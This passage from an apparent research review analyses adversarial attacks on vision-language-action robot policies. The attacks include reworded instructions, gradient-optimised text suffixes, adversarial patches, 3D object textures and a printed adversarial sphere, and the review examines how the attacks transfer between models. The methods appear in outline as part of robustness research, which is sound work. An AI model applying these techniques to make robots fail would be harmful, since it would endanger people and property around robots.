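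Watts and Cui suggest that π0.5 uses language only where it learned to during training. The strongest evidence is a comparison between tasks inside and outside its fine-tuning data. Convoluted rewordings lowered success from 97% to 47% on tasks from that data, but only from 52% to 48% on LIBERO tasks outside it, a difference too small to matter. Similarly, a single edit made a significant difference for 44% of the pairs tested on familiar tasks but only 5% on unfamiliar ones, about what chance would produce. A general inability to handle complicated instructions should have hurt both kinds of task.

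They also used these results to repair instructions without changing the policy. A language model turned thousands of scored phrasings into 10 to 20 written rules, and a second model used the rules to rewrite each instruction before the robot moved. The rules include:

- Keep everyday nouns, such as "plate" instead of "dish".
- Keep "coke", and don't replace it with "cola", "soda" or "can".
- Replace "onto" with "on" and "into" with "in".

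On 12 tasks not used to make the rules, rewriting instructions with the rules raised π0's success rate by 16% to 27% in relative terms. On convoluted instructions, the rate rose from 24.5% to about 31%, while rewriting without the rules brought no improvement. For π0.5, the rules raised success on familiar LIBERO tasks from 93.6% to 97.8% and made no difference on unfamiliar ones. These gains show that the original wording caused some failures on tasks the policies could do, although π0 still failed most of the time.

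Familiarity isn't the whole explanation. "Turn on the stove" is part of one of LIBERO's own instructions, yet it did far worse than "fire up the stove". The familiar phrase may have triggered a movement memorised for a different task. Adding "purple" to "eggplant" raised π0's score on one task and lowered it by 30 points on another. Watts and Cui leave the cause of this sensitivity to wording open.

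#### Training on the missing language

If missing training phrases cause the failures, adding them should help. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT with Chinese instructions, which raised its success on Goal from 9.8% to 76.4% and on Spatial from 55.8% to 94.0%. So OpenVLA-OFT could learn to connect Chinese words to the scene from examples. Of 100 failures the researchers examined in the multilingual tests, 53 first went wrong when the robot moved towards a target and 18 when it tried to grasp. This looks like a grounding error caused by missing data.

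They checked the translations by translating each instruction back into English, and the policies' predictions for the back-translations agreed with those for the originals 98% to 99% of the time. This agreement is less convincing on suites where a policy barely uses the instruction, because its predictions would agree even if the translation were wrong. The high success after training in Chinese is better evidence that the Chinese instructions, at least, were usable.

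### The same wording can cause different failures

INT-ACT, a set of 50 simulated tasks from *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), measures both task success and whether the gripper came close to the correct object at any point in the rollout. The table shows what happened when the researchers replaced common verbs with rarer, more elaborate phrases.

| Policy | Task success | Approached the right object |
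|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA | 39.6% to 29.2% | 100% to 52.1% |
| Magma | 29.2% to 27.1% | 96.5% to 90.6% |
| π0, robot training on BridgeData V2 only | 68.1% to 58.0% | 100% to 99.3% |
| π0, fine-tuned from the released model | 47.6% to 38.5% | 99.0% to 88.9% |
| The same, with paraphrased instructions | 56.6% to 45.1% | 98.6% to 98.6% |

The same rewording lowered the success rates of SpatialVLA and the first π0 by almost the same amount, about 10 points. But SpatialVLA often failed to approach the right object, while π0 nearly always approached it and then failed later. Similar drops in success rate therefore don't show that a rewording transfers between policies because of a common fault.

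Other rewordings affected some policies more than others. When an instruction also mentioned an irrelevant object with "not" or "don't", the fine-tuned π0's success rate fell by 24 points, while SpatialVLA's did not fall.

Training on paraphrases helped only partly. It raised π0's success under changed verbs from 38.5% to 45.1%, but success was still 11.5 points lower than with the original verbs. When a description such as "a purple object" replaced the object's name, success was no better than without paraphrase training. This is the best evidence here against a simple lack of phrases, although the added paraphrases may not have covered such descriptions. (Watts and Cui tested this same version of π0, so the large swings they found had survived paraphrase training.)

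Fang and colleagues also questioned PaliGemma, the base model for π0, about the objects and instructions, and found that it understood a good deal before any robot training. They conclude that training on robot actions fails to preserve the base model's language ability. If so, policies with unrelated base models can develop similar weaknesses to rewording because they are trained in similar ways. The experiment tested fixed rewordings on every policy and did not optimise attacks on one policy and transfer them to another, so it does not directly measure overfitting to a proxy.

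### Optimised text suffixes

Some text attacks use the model's gradients to choose word fragments that cause the largest error, without trying to make the text sound natural. The fragments often follow the normal instruction as a suffix. In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) credit Jones, Robey and colleagues (2025) with the first such attack on VLA models, and write that prompts optimised on one model could transfer to others.

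Yan and colleagues' own collection of attacks, VLA-Fool, includes a version that keeps the instruction grammatical. Its experiments all attack one fine-tuned OpenVLA, so they don't test transfer. Some of the attacks also change the task, for example by replacing "red" with "blue" or "smallest" with "second smallest". Yan and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when the new instruction was less similar to the original, which is unsurprising if some of the less similar instructions ask for a different task.

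| Change to the instruction | Average failure rate |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted gradient search | 79.2% |
| Vague references, such as "the object" | 74.1% |
| Changed or missing attributes | 56.4% |
| Added negation or changed comparison | 52.3% |
| Vaguer positions and quantities | 39.9% |
| Random code at the end | 82.3% |

These rates include failures that would have happened anyway, which other laboratories measured at 24% to 31% for OpenVLA on LIBERO. With only five trials per task, small differences could be due to chance, but adding random code after an intact instruction caused more failures than changing what the instruction asked for. OpenVLA can therefore fail badly on unfamiliar text even when the prompt contains the whole original instruction.

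Suffixes should transfer better between models with the same language model, because a suffix exploits how a particular language model processes odd fragments. Gupta and colleagues found this pattern in vision-language models. Natural rewordings should transfer between policies that learned from similar instructions, even if their language models differ. OpenVLA and CronusVLA 0.5B would make a good test, because they have different language models but learned from many of the same robot recordings. If rewordings transfer between them and suffixes don't, shared training data is the likely reason.

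### Separating shared phrases from a shared fault

A stronger experiment would control the training phrases directly. Researchers could fine-tune OpenVLA and π0.5 twice each on the same LIBERO demonstrations, once with the usual short instructions and once with long, detailed ones. They would then use the short-instruction OpenVLA to search for rewordings, and test those rewordings on the other three policies.

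| Victim | If the cause is shared phrases | If the cause is a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, short instructions | Transfers | Transfers |
| OpenVLA, long instructions | Mostly fails to transfer | Transfers |
| π0.5, long instructions | Mostly fails to transfer | Transfers |

The published DAERT results on LIBERO cover only the first row, where both explanations predict the same outcome. The long training instructions should not include the test sentences, and an initial test should confirm that each policy follows its own instructions by switching tasks when the instruction changes. A second search, starting from a long-instruction policy, would check whether the result depends on long sentences being harder in general.

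## Overfitting to images, simulators and cameras

An attacker optimises a patch on a particular set of images, which often come from one simulator and one camera position. If the patch fails on another robot, the cause may be a change in lighting or viewpoint rather than the robot's model. The patch may also work on another policy because both policies learned from the same simulated scenes, just as two policies can fail on the same rewording because they learned from the same sentences.

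### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers can separate these causes by changing one factor and keeping the others fixed.

| Factor | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | The frames used to optimise the patch | Proxy, number of frames, victims, test scenes |
| Simulator | The program that draws the test scenes | Patch, policy, objects, lighting, camera |
| Camera | Its position in the test | Patch, policy, objects, lighting |
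| Model | The victim | Patch, test scenes, camera |

Each new simulator or camera position needs its own clean and noise runs, because either change can make a policy fail without any attack. The effect of the change on the attack is then the difference between two excess drops:

$$
\Delta E = \big(s_{\text{control}}^{\text{new}} - s_{\text{attacked}}^{\text{new}}\big) - \big(s_{\text{control}}^{\text{old}} - s_{\text{attacked}}^{\text{old}}\big)
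$$

This difference is imprecise because it combines four measured success rates. With 400 rollouts per rate and rates near 50%, its standard error is 5 percentage points, so an apparent loss of 8 points could be due to chance. If only the training images change, the noise control is the same for both patches and cancels out.

### Simulated and real training images

Fu and colleagues made one set of patches with simulated images from LIBERO and another with real recordings from BridgeData V2, then tested both sets in LIBERO. UADA, the older attack on predicted movements, caused an average failure rate of 37.53% on other policies when made with simulated images and 18.68% when made with real ones. For VLA-Hijack, which makes the patch resemble a robot arm, the rates were 61.64% and 63.68%, respectively. Fu and colleagues conclude that the older patches depend heavily on the kind of images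 used to make them.

However, the proxy also changed, from the OpenVLA policy for the Spatial suite in the first test to the original OpenVLA in the second. The Spatial policy then became a victim, which raised the number of victims from 11 to 12. The table gives failure rates for the 11 victims that both tests share.

| Victims | UADA, simulated images | UADA, real images | VLA-Hijack, simulated images | VLA-Hijack, real images |
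|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three OpenVLA policies | 96.2% | 38.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Four UniVLA policies | 18.4% | 9.4% | 73.6% | 73.5% |
| Four CronusVLA policies | 12.7% | 10.9% | 21.1% | 17.8% |
| All 11 | 37.5% | 17.7% | 61.6% | 60.4% |

On the same victims, VLA-Hijack became slightly weaker with real images. About 80% of UADA's decline came from the three OpenVLA policies. These policies and the first proxy had been fine-tuned in LIBERO, but the second proxy had not, so the change of proxy could explain much of the decline.

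The UADA patches made with real images may also be weak in general, since they had little more effect than noise even on OpenVLA's own LIBERO policies. Making one more set of patches on the original OpenVLA with LIBERO images, and another on the Spatial policy with real recordings, would separate the causes.

Pang and colleagues replaced simulated images with real ones while keeping the same proxy, Prismatic-7B, on which OpenVLA is based. The success rate under their combined attack changed by less than 1 percentage point on both models tested, from 33.2% to 32.9% on OpenVLA and from 45.95% to 46.85% on UniVLA.

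Their semantic loss, which suppresses evidence of the things instructions mention, was the exception. It worked better with real images, lowering OpenVLA's success rate to 36.9%, compared with 41.4% with simulated ones. But the real set was also larger, with 6,000 frames, while the LIBERO set for Spatial, for example, had 500. When Pang and colleagues cut the real set to the size of the simulated one, OpenVLA's success rate was 39.2%. About half of the improvement therefore came from having more images, and the other half from using real ones. The results on UniVLA were similar.

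These results may not apply to every proxy. Prismatic had no robot training in either LIBERO or BridgeData V2, so neither set of images was especially familiar to it. A policy fine-tuned in LIBERO might have quirks that appear only on LIBERO images.

Pang and colleagues also tested UADA patches from OpenVLA on π0.5. The success rate of π0.5 was 82.9% with patches made from real images and 87.7% with patches made from simulated ones, so real images made the attack stronger, the opposite of what Fu and colleagues found. This comparison has the same weakness if the OpenVLA checkpoint changed along with the images. Still, there is no good evidence that patches made with real images generally transfer worse to simulated robots.

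### Object textures and the renderer

An attacker can also recolour an object that the robot has to handle. *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) optimises such textures for objects in LIBERO, which runs on the physics simulator MuJoCo. MuJoCo provides no gradients for an object's colours, so *Tex3D* draws the object with a second program, Nvdiffrast, which does, and pastes it into MuJoCo's picture of the rest of the scene. The optimisation gives most weight to frames in which the scene changes quickly, such as those at the moment of grasping.

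A texture made this way could overfit to the second renderer. Chen and colleagues checked that OpenVLA's failure rate without an attack differed by at most 1.2 percentage points between images from MuJoCo alone and the combined images. This shows that the policy can work with both kinds of image, but comparing the finished texture's effect in both would be a stricter check.

Their ablation gives a better idea of how much the renderer matters. The texture normally made OpenVLA fail 88.1% of the time. The failure rate fell to 76.8% when the two programs used different lighting, and to 65.8% when the object's position and perspective didn't match. The model was the same throughout, so its weights didn't cause these drops. Drawing the whole scene in Nvdiffrast lowered the failure rate by only 3.5 points.

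#### Transfer between model families

Chen and colleagues also tested each texture on policies they had not used to make it. The table shows average failure rates. The last column is the effect of the transferred texture divided by the effect of a texture made on the victim, where each effect is the failure rate minus the failure rate under a noise texture.

| Texture made on | Victim | Noise texture | Transferred texture | Texture made on the victim | Share that carries over |
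|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | 7.2% | 66.7% | 76.1% | 86% |
| π0 | π0.5 | 7.4% | 54.8% | 69.3% | 77% |
| OpenVLA | π0 | 10.7% | 39.7% | 71.8% | 47% |
| OpenVLA | π0.5 | 7.4% | 32.1% | 69.3% | 40% |
| π0 | OpenVLA | 31.1% | 52.5% | 88.2% | 37% |
| π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | 7.2% | 42.7% | 76.1% | 52% |

The textures lost some of their effect on the other model family but still caused far more failures than noise. The texture made on OpenVLA raised π0's failure rate by 29 points more than a noise texture did, whereas the UPA-RFAS patch made on OpenVLA lowered π0's success by only six points in total. One likely reason is that the texture covers the object the robot has to find.

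The textures may also transfer because the policies share training images. All four learned LIBERO's tasks from images in which each object has its normal colours, so they may all struggle with a strange-looking one. Simple recolouring doesn't explain the damage to OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, because plain green, red, yellow or blue objects raised their failure rates by at most 8.8 points. But the optimised textures blend smoothly between many colours, so a random texture with equally smooth blends would be a closer control than noise. Testing the optimised textures on policies trained with varied object colours would show whether transfer depends on the shared images.

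These textures are also less universal than a patch. Each one is fitted to the shape of a particular object, so it works across frames and viewpoints but can't simply be reused for another task.

### A textured sphere on the table

In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the Universal Adversarial Object, a patterned sphere with a radius of 3 cm. They tested it on π0 and on RDT, a policy that uses diffusion to generate movements for two-armed robots. The optimisation needs no gradients. It changes the pattern slightly in two opposite directions, runs the task with each version, and moves towards the more damaging one.

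The optimisation alternates between π0 and RDT, so both models are proxies as well as victims. The results show that a single object can harm two quite different policies if the attacker optimises it on both, but they don't measure transfer to an unseen model.

The table gives average success rates over 13 simulated tasks, recalculated from the results for each task.

| Policy and scene | Without the sphere | With the sphere | Drop |
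|---|---|---|---|
| π0, tidy table | 76.7% | 36.8% | 39.9 points |
| π0, cluttered scene | 35.7% | 1.8% | 33.8 points |
| RDT, tidy table | 59.5% | 27.2% | 32.3 points |
| RDT, cluttered scene | 33.2% | 2.0% | 31.2 points |

An ordinary ball might cause a good part of the drop in success, but the experiment has no plain or randomly patterned sphere as a control. The adversarial sphere is 6 cm across, so it can block the arm or hide an object. The cluttered scenes add unrelated objects and vary the lighting and materials. They lowered π0's success by 41 points without any adversarial object, slightly more than the sphere did on the tidy table.

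Yang and colleagues then printed the sphere and tested it on a real two-armed robot. Over five tasks, π0's success rate fell from 60.2% to 28.4%, and RDT's from 43.2% to 17.6%. They report that about 82% of the simulated drop carried over to the real robot. But even without the sphere, the real robot succeeded less often than the simulated one. As a share of the successes without the sphere, the drop was slightly larger on the real robot than in simulation on the same tasks, at 53% versus 51% for π0 and 59% versus 54% for RDT.

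### Objects and patches seen only part of the time

An adversarial object may be visible to only some of a robot's cameras. On the tidy table, the sphere lowered π0's success by 39.9 points when it was visible to three cameras, 31.2 when visible to two and 18.6 when visible to only one. It lowered success more when visible only to the wrist cameras (21.3 points) than when visible only to the overhead camera (14.9 points). Yang and colleagues suggest that wrist images matter more for the tasks, but a sphere visible to the wrist cameras is also likely to be near the hand, where it can get in the way.

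*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one that introduced UADA, uses "partially observable" differently, to mean that the attacker sees only the first frames of a rollout. The finished patch then appears in every later frame. OpenVLA's average failure rate was 58.7% when the attacker had 10 frames, 81.0% with 30 and 80.7% with 40. A patch can therefore keep working on later frames that differ from those used to make it.

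This doesn't show transfer between models, because the attacker uses the victim's own attention maps and predictions. The failure rates are also hard to compare with those of other studies. With 10 frames, UADA's failure rate on the Long suite was 12.0%, but other laboratories found that OpenVLA fails about half of those tasks with no patch.

#### Damage that remains after the patch is gone

A patch can cause a failure even after it leaves the camera's view. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed patches partway through simulated rollouts and let OpenVLA-OFT finish with clean images. They made the patches with EDPA, the attack on encoder features. The table shows how often the robot still completed the task when they removed the patch five action chunks, or two seconds, after it first clearly affected the robot's movements.

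| Before the removal | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| EDPA patch | 36.2% | 39.3% |
| Random patch | 95.7% | 93.3% |
| Random movement errors as large as EDPA's | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| The same, always in one direction | 87.0% | 85.4% |

The last two controls show that neither the size of the movement errors nor a constant direction explains why the robot recovered so rarely. The original OpenVLA also recovered less often after the EDPA patch than after a random one, by 39.4 points on Long.

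In a transfer test, the victim's failure rate depends both on how much the patch changes its movements and on how well it recovers. Two policies may make equally large errors, but if one corrects them and finishes the task, its low failure rate would hide the transfer. Comparing the victim's predicted movements on the same frames with and without the patch would show whether the patch still changes them.

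Wu and colleagues also found errors in how LIBERO restores a saved scene. The standard snapshot omits the gripper's internal command and some scene details. These omissions changed individual pixels by up to 198 of 255 brightness levels, so two runs from the same saved state could differ even without an attack. Researchers who compare clean and attacked rollouts from saved states should first check that a clean rollout repeats exactly.

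### What the real-robot trials establish

The table lists the proxies and victims for these attacks, along with the number of trials on physical robots.

| Attack | Proxy | Victims | Unseen model tested? | Real-robot trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Adversarial Object | π0 and RDT together | π0 and RDT | No | Five tasks, number of trials not stated |
| Tex3D | Four policies in turn | The same four | Yes, in simulation | 100 per task |
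| Patch made from the first frames | The victim | OpenVLA and Hume | No | 100 with the patch and 100 without |
| EDPA, removed partway | The victim | OpenVLA-OFT and OpenVLA | No | None |
| UPA-RFAS | OpenVLA | A real robot in a black-box test | Yes, according to the paper | Nine with the patch |

In the 100 trials with a patch made from the first frames, OpenVLA's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on the other. Both drops are far larger than chance would produce. But the patch was an 18 cm print on a rigid support, placed facing the camera, and no trial used an unoptimised print in its place, so the results show only that the board and its pattern together are harmful.

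Tex3D's textures caused failure rates of about 67% on a real robot arm, compared with 50% to 57% for flat patches optimised for varied viewing conditions. The paper's main text doesn't name the policy that controlled the arm, so this result doesn't show that the attack transfers between models.

#### Nine failures out of nine

Lu and colleagues tested UPA-RFAS on three real-world tasks, three times each, and the robot failed every time. They take this as evidence of strong transfer, but don't report how often the robot succeeded without the patch or with an unoptimised one.

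If the nine trials are independent, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the failure rate starts at 66.4%. But attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome. In the extreme case, where all three attempts at a task always do, there are only three independent observations, and the interval starts at 29.2%.

What the nine failures say about the optimised pattern depends on how often the robot would have failed anyway, with an ordinary patch in view:

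| Failure rate with an ordinary patch | Chance of nine failures in nine trials |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 4.0% |
| 80% | 13.4% |
| 90% | 38.7% |

A high failure rate is quite possible without an optimised pattern. In *Phantom Menace*, a study of attacks on robot sensors, Lu, Chen and colleagues found that OpenVLA failed five of ten trials on a real arm with no attack. With so few trials, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 19% to 81%, and a patch without an optimised pattern might raise it further.

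Nine trials with a matched control patch would have helped. The robot would have had to succeed in at least five of these control trials for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in Fisher's exact test. Without that control, the nine failures could have been caused by strong transfer or by the placement of a large piece of paper, whatever was printed on it.

### Smoothing, lighting and viewpoint

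Lu and colleagues suggest that real robots are harder to attack because their controllers smooth the movements. A simple smoothing controller mixes each new command a_t with the previous output u_{t−1}:

$$
u_t = (1-\beta)\,a_t + \beta\,u_{t-1}
$$

Smoothing reduces alternating errors much more than steady ones. Suppose β is 0.8. If a patch pushes the arm 1 cm to the left at every step, the smoothed output is soon off by the full 1 cm. If the push alternates between left and right, the error shrinks to (1 − 0.8)/(1 + 0.8), or about 0.11 cm.

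This could weaken part of the sphere's attack, because one of its losses rewards sudden changes of direction. EDPA's errors are steadier: Wu and colleagues found that its errors at consecutive action chunks on Long had a cosine similarity of 0.81, compared with 0.37 for a random patch. Smoothing could therefore reduce the harm from the noise control more than the harm from the attack. Recording both the policy's commands and the arm's movements would show how much the controller removed.

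But smoothing can't explain the weaker results that Lu and colleagues report for patches made from real recordings, because they ran those tests in LIBERO.

Lighting can make unrelated policies fail together even if no attack transfers. *Phantom Menace* used lasers, projectors, electromagnetic interference and ultrasound to disturb the cameras of four policies, without fitting a pattern to any proxy. On the real arm, a laser pointed at the camera made all four fail ten times out of ten. They failed because the cameras were not delivering usable pictures, so the result doesn't show that the models share a weakness. Glare from a glossy sticker could have a similar but milder effect, so the control patch should use the same ink and paper as the adversarial one.

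The simulator can also underestimate such effects. Under strong light projection, π0's average success rate in LIBERO fell only from 94.2% to 91.2%. On the real arm, the same model family went from ten successes in ten trials to one. However, the policies on the real arm had been fine-tuned on only an hour of recordings for one task, so the two tests differed in the model as well as the setting.

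Changing the camera angle can weaken an attack even when the victim is the proxy itself. In Tex3D's simulated comparison, a flat patch caused failures 100% of the time from the usual angle but 67.4% of the time after the angle changed. The patch may have lost more of its effect than these figures show, because the new view itself probably caused some of the remaining failures.

Even the camera's distance matters, because it changes how much of the image a patch fills. Lu and colleagues made patches of several sizes on OpenVLA and tested them on OpenVLA-OFT:

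| Share of the image covered | Victim success rate |
|---|---|
| 3% | 79.75% |
| 5% | 61.5% |
| 7% | 39.0% |
| 10% | 20.75% |

A patch's area in the image is inversely proportional to the square of its distance from the camera. Moving the camera 29% farther away would shrink a patch from 5% of the image to 3%. If a printed patch follows the same trend, this move alone would cut the drop in success from 35.5 points to about 17. Before attributing a failed transfer to the proxy, researchers should check that the patch fills the same share of the victim's image as it did of the proxy's.
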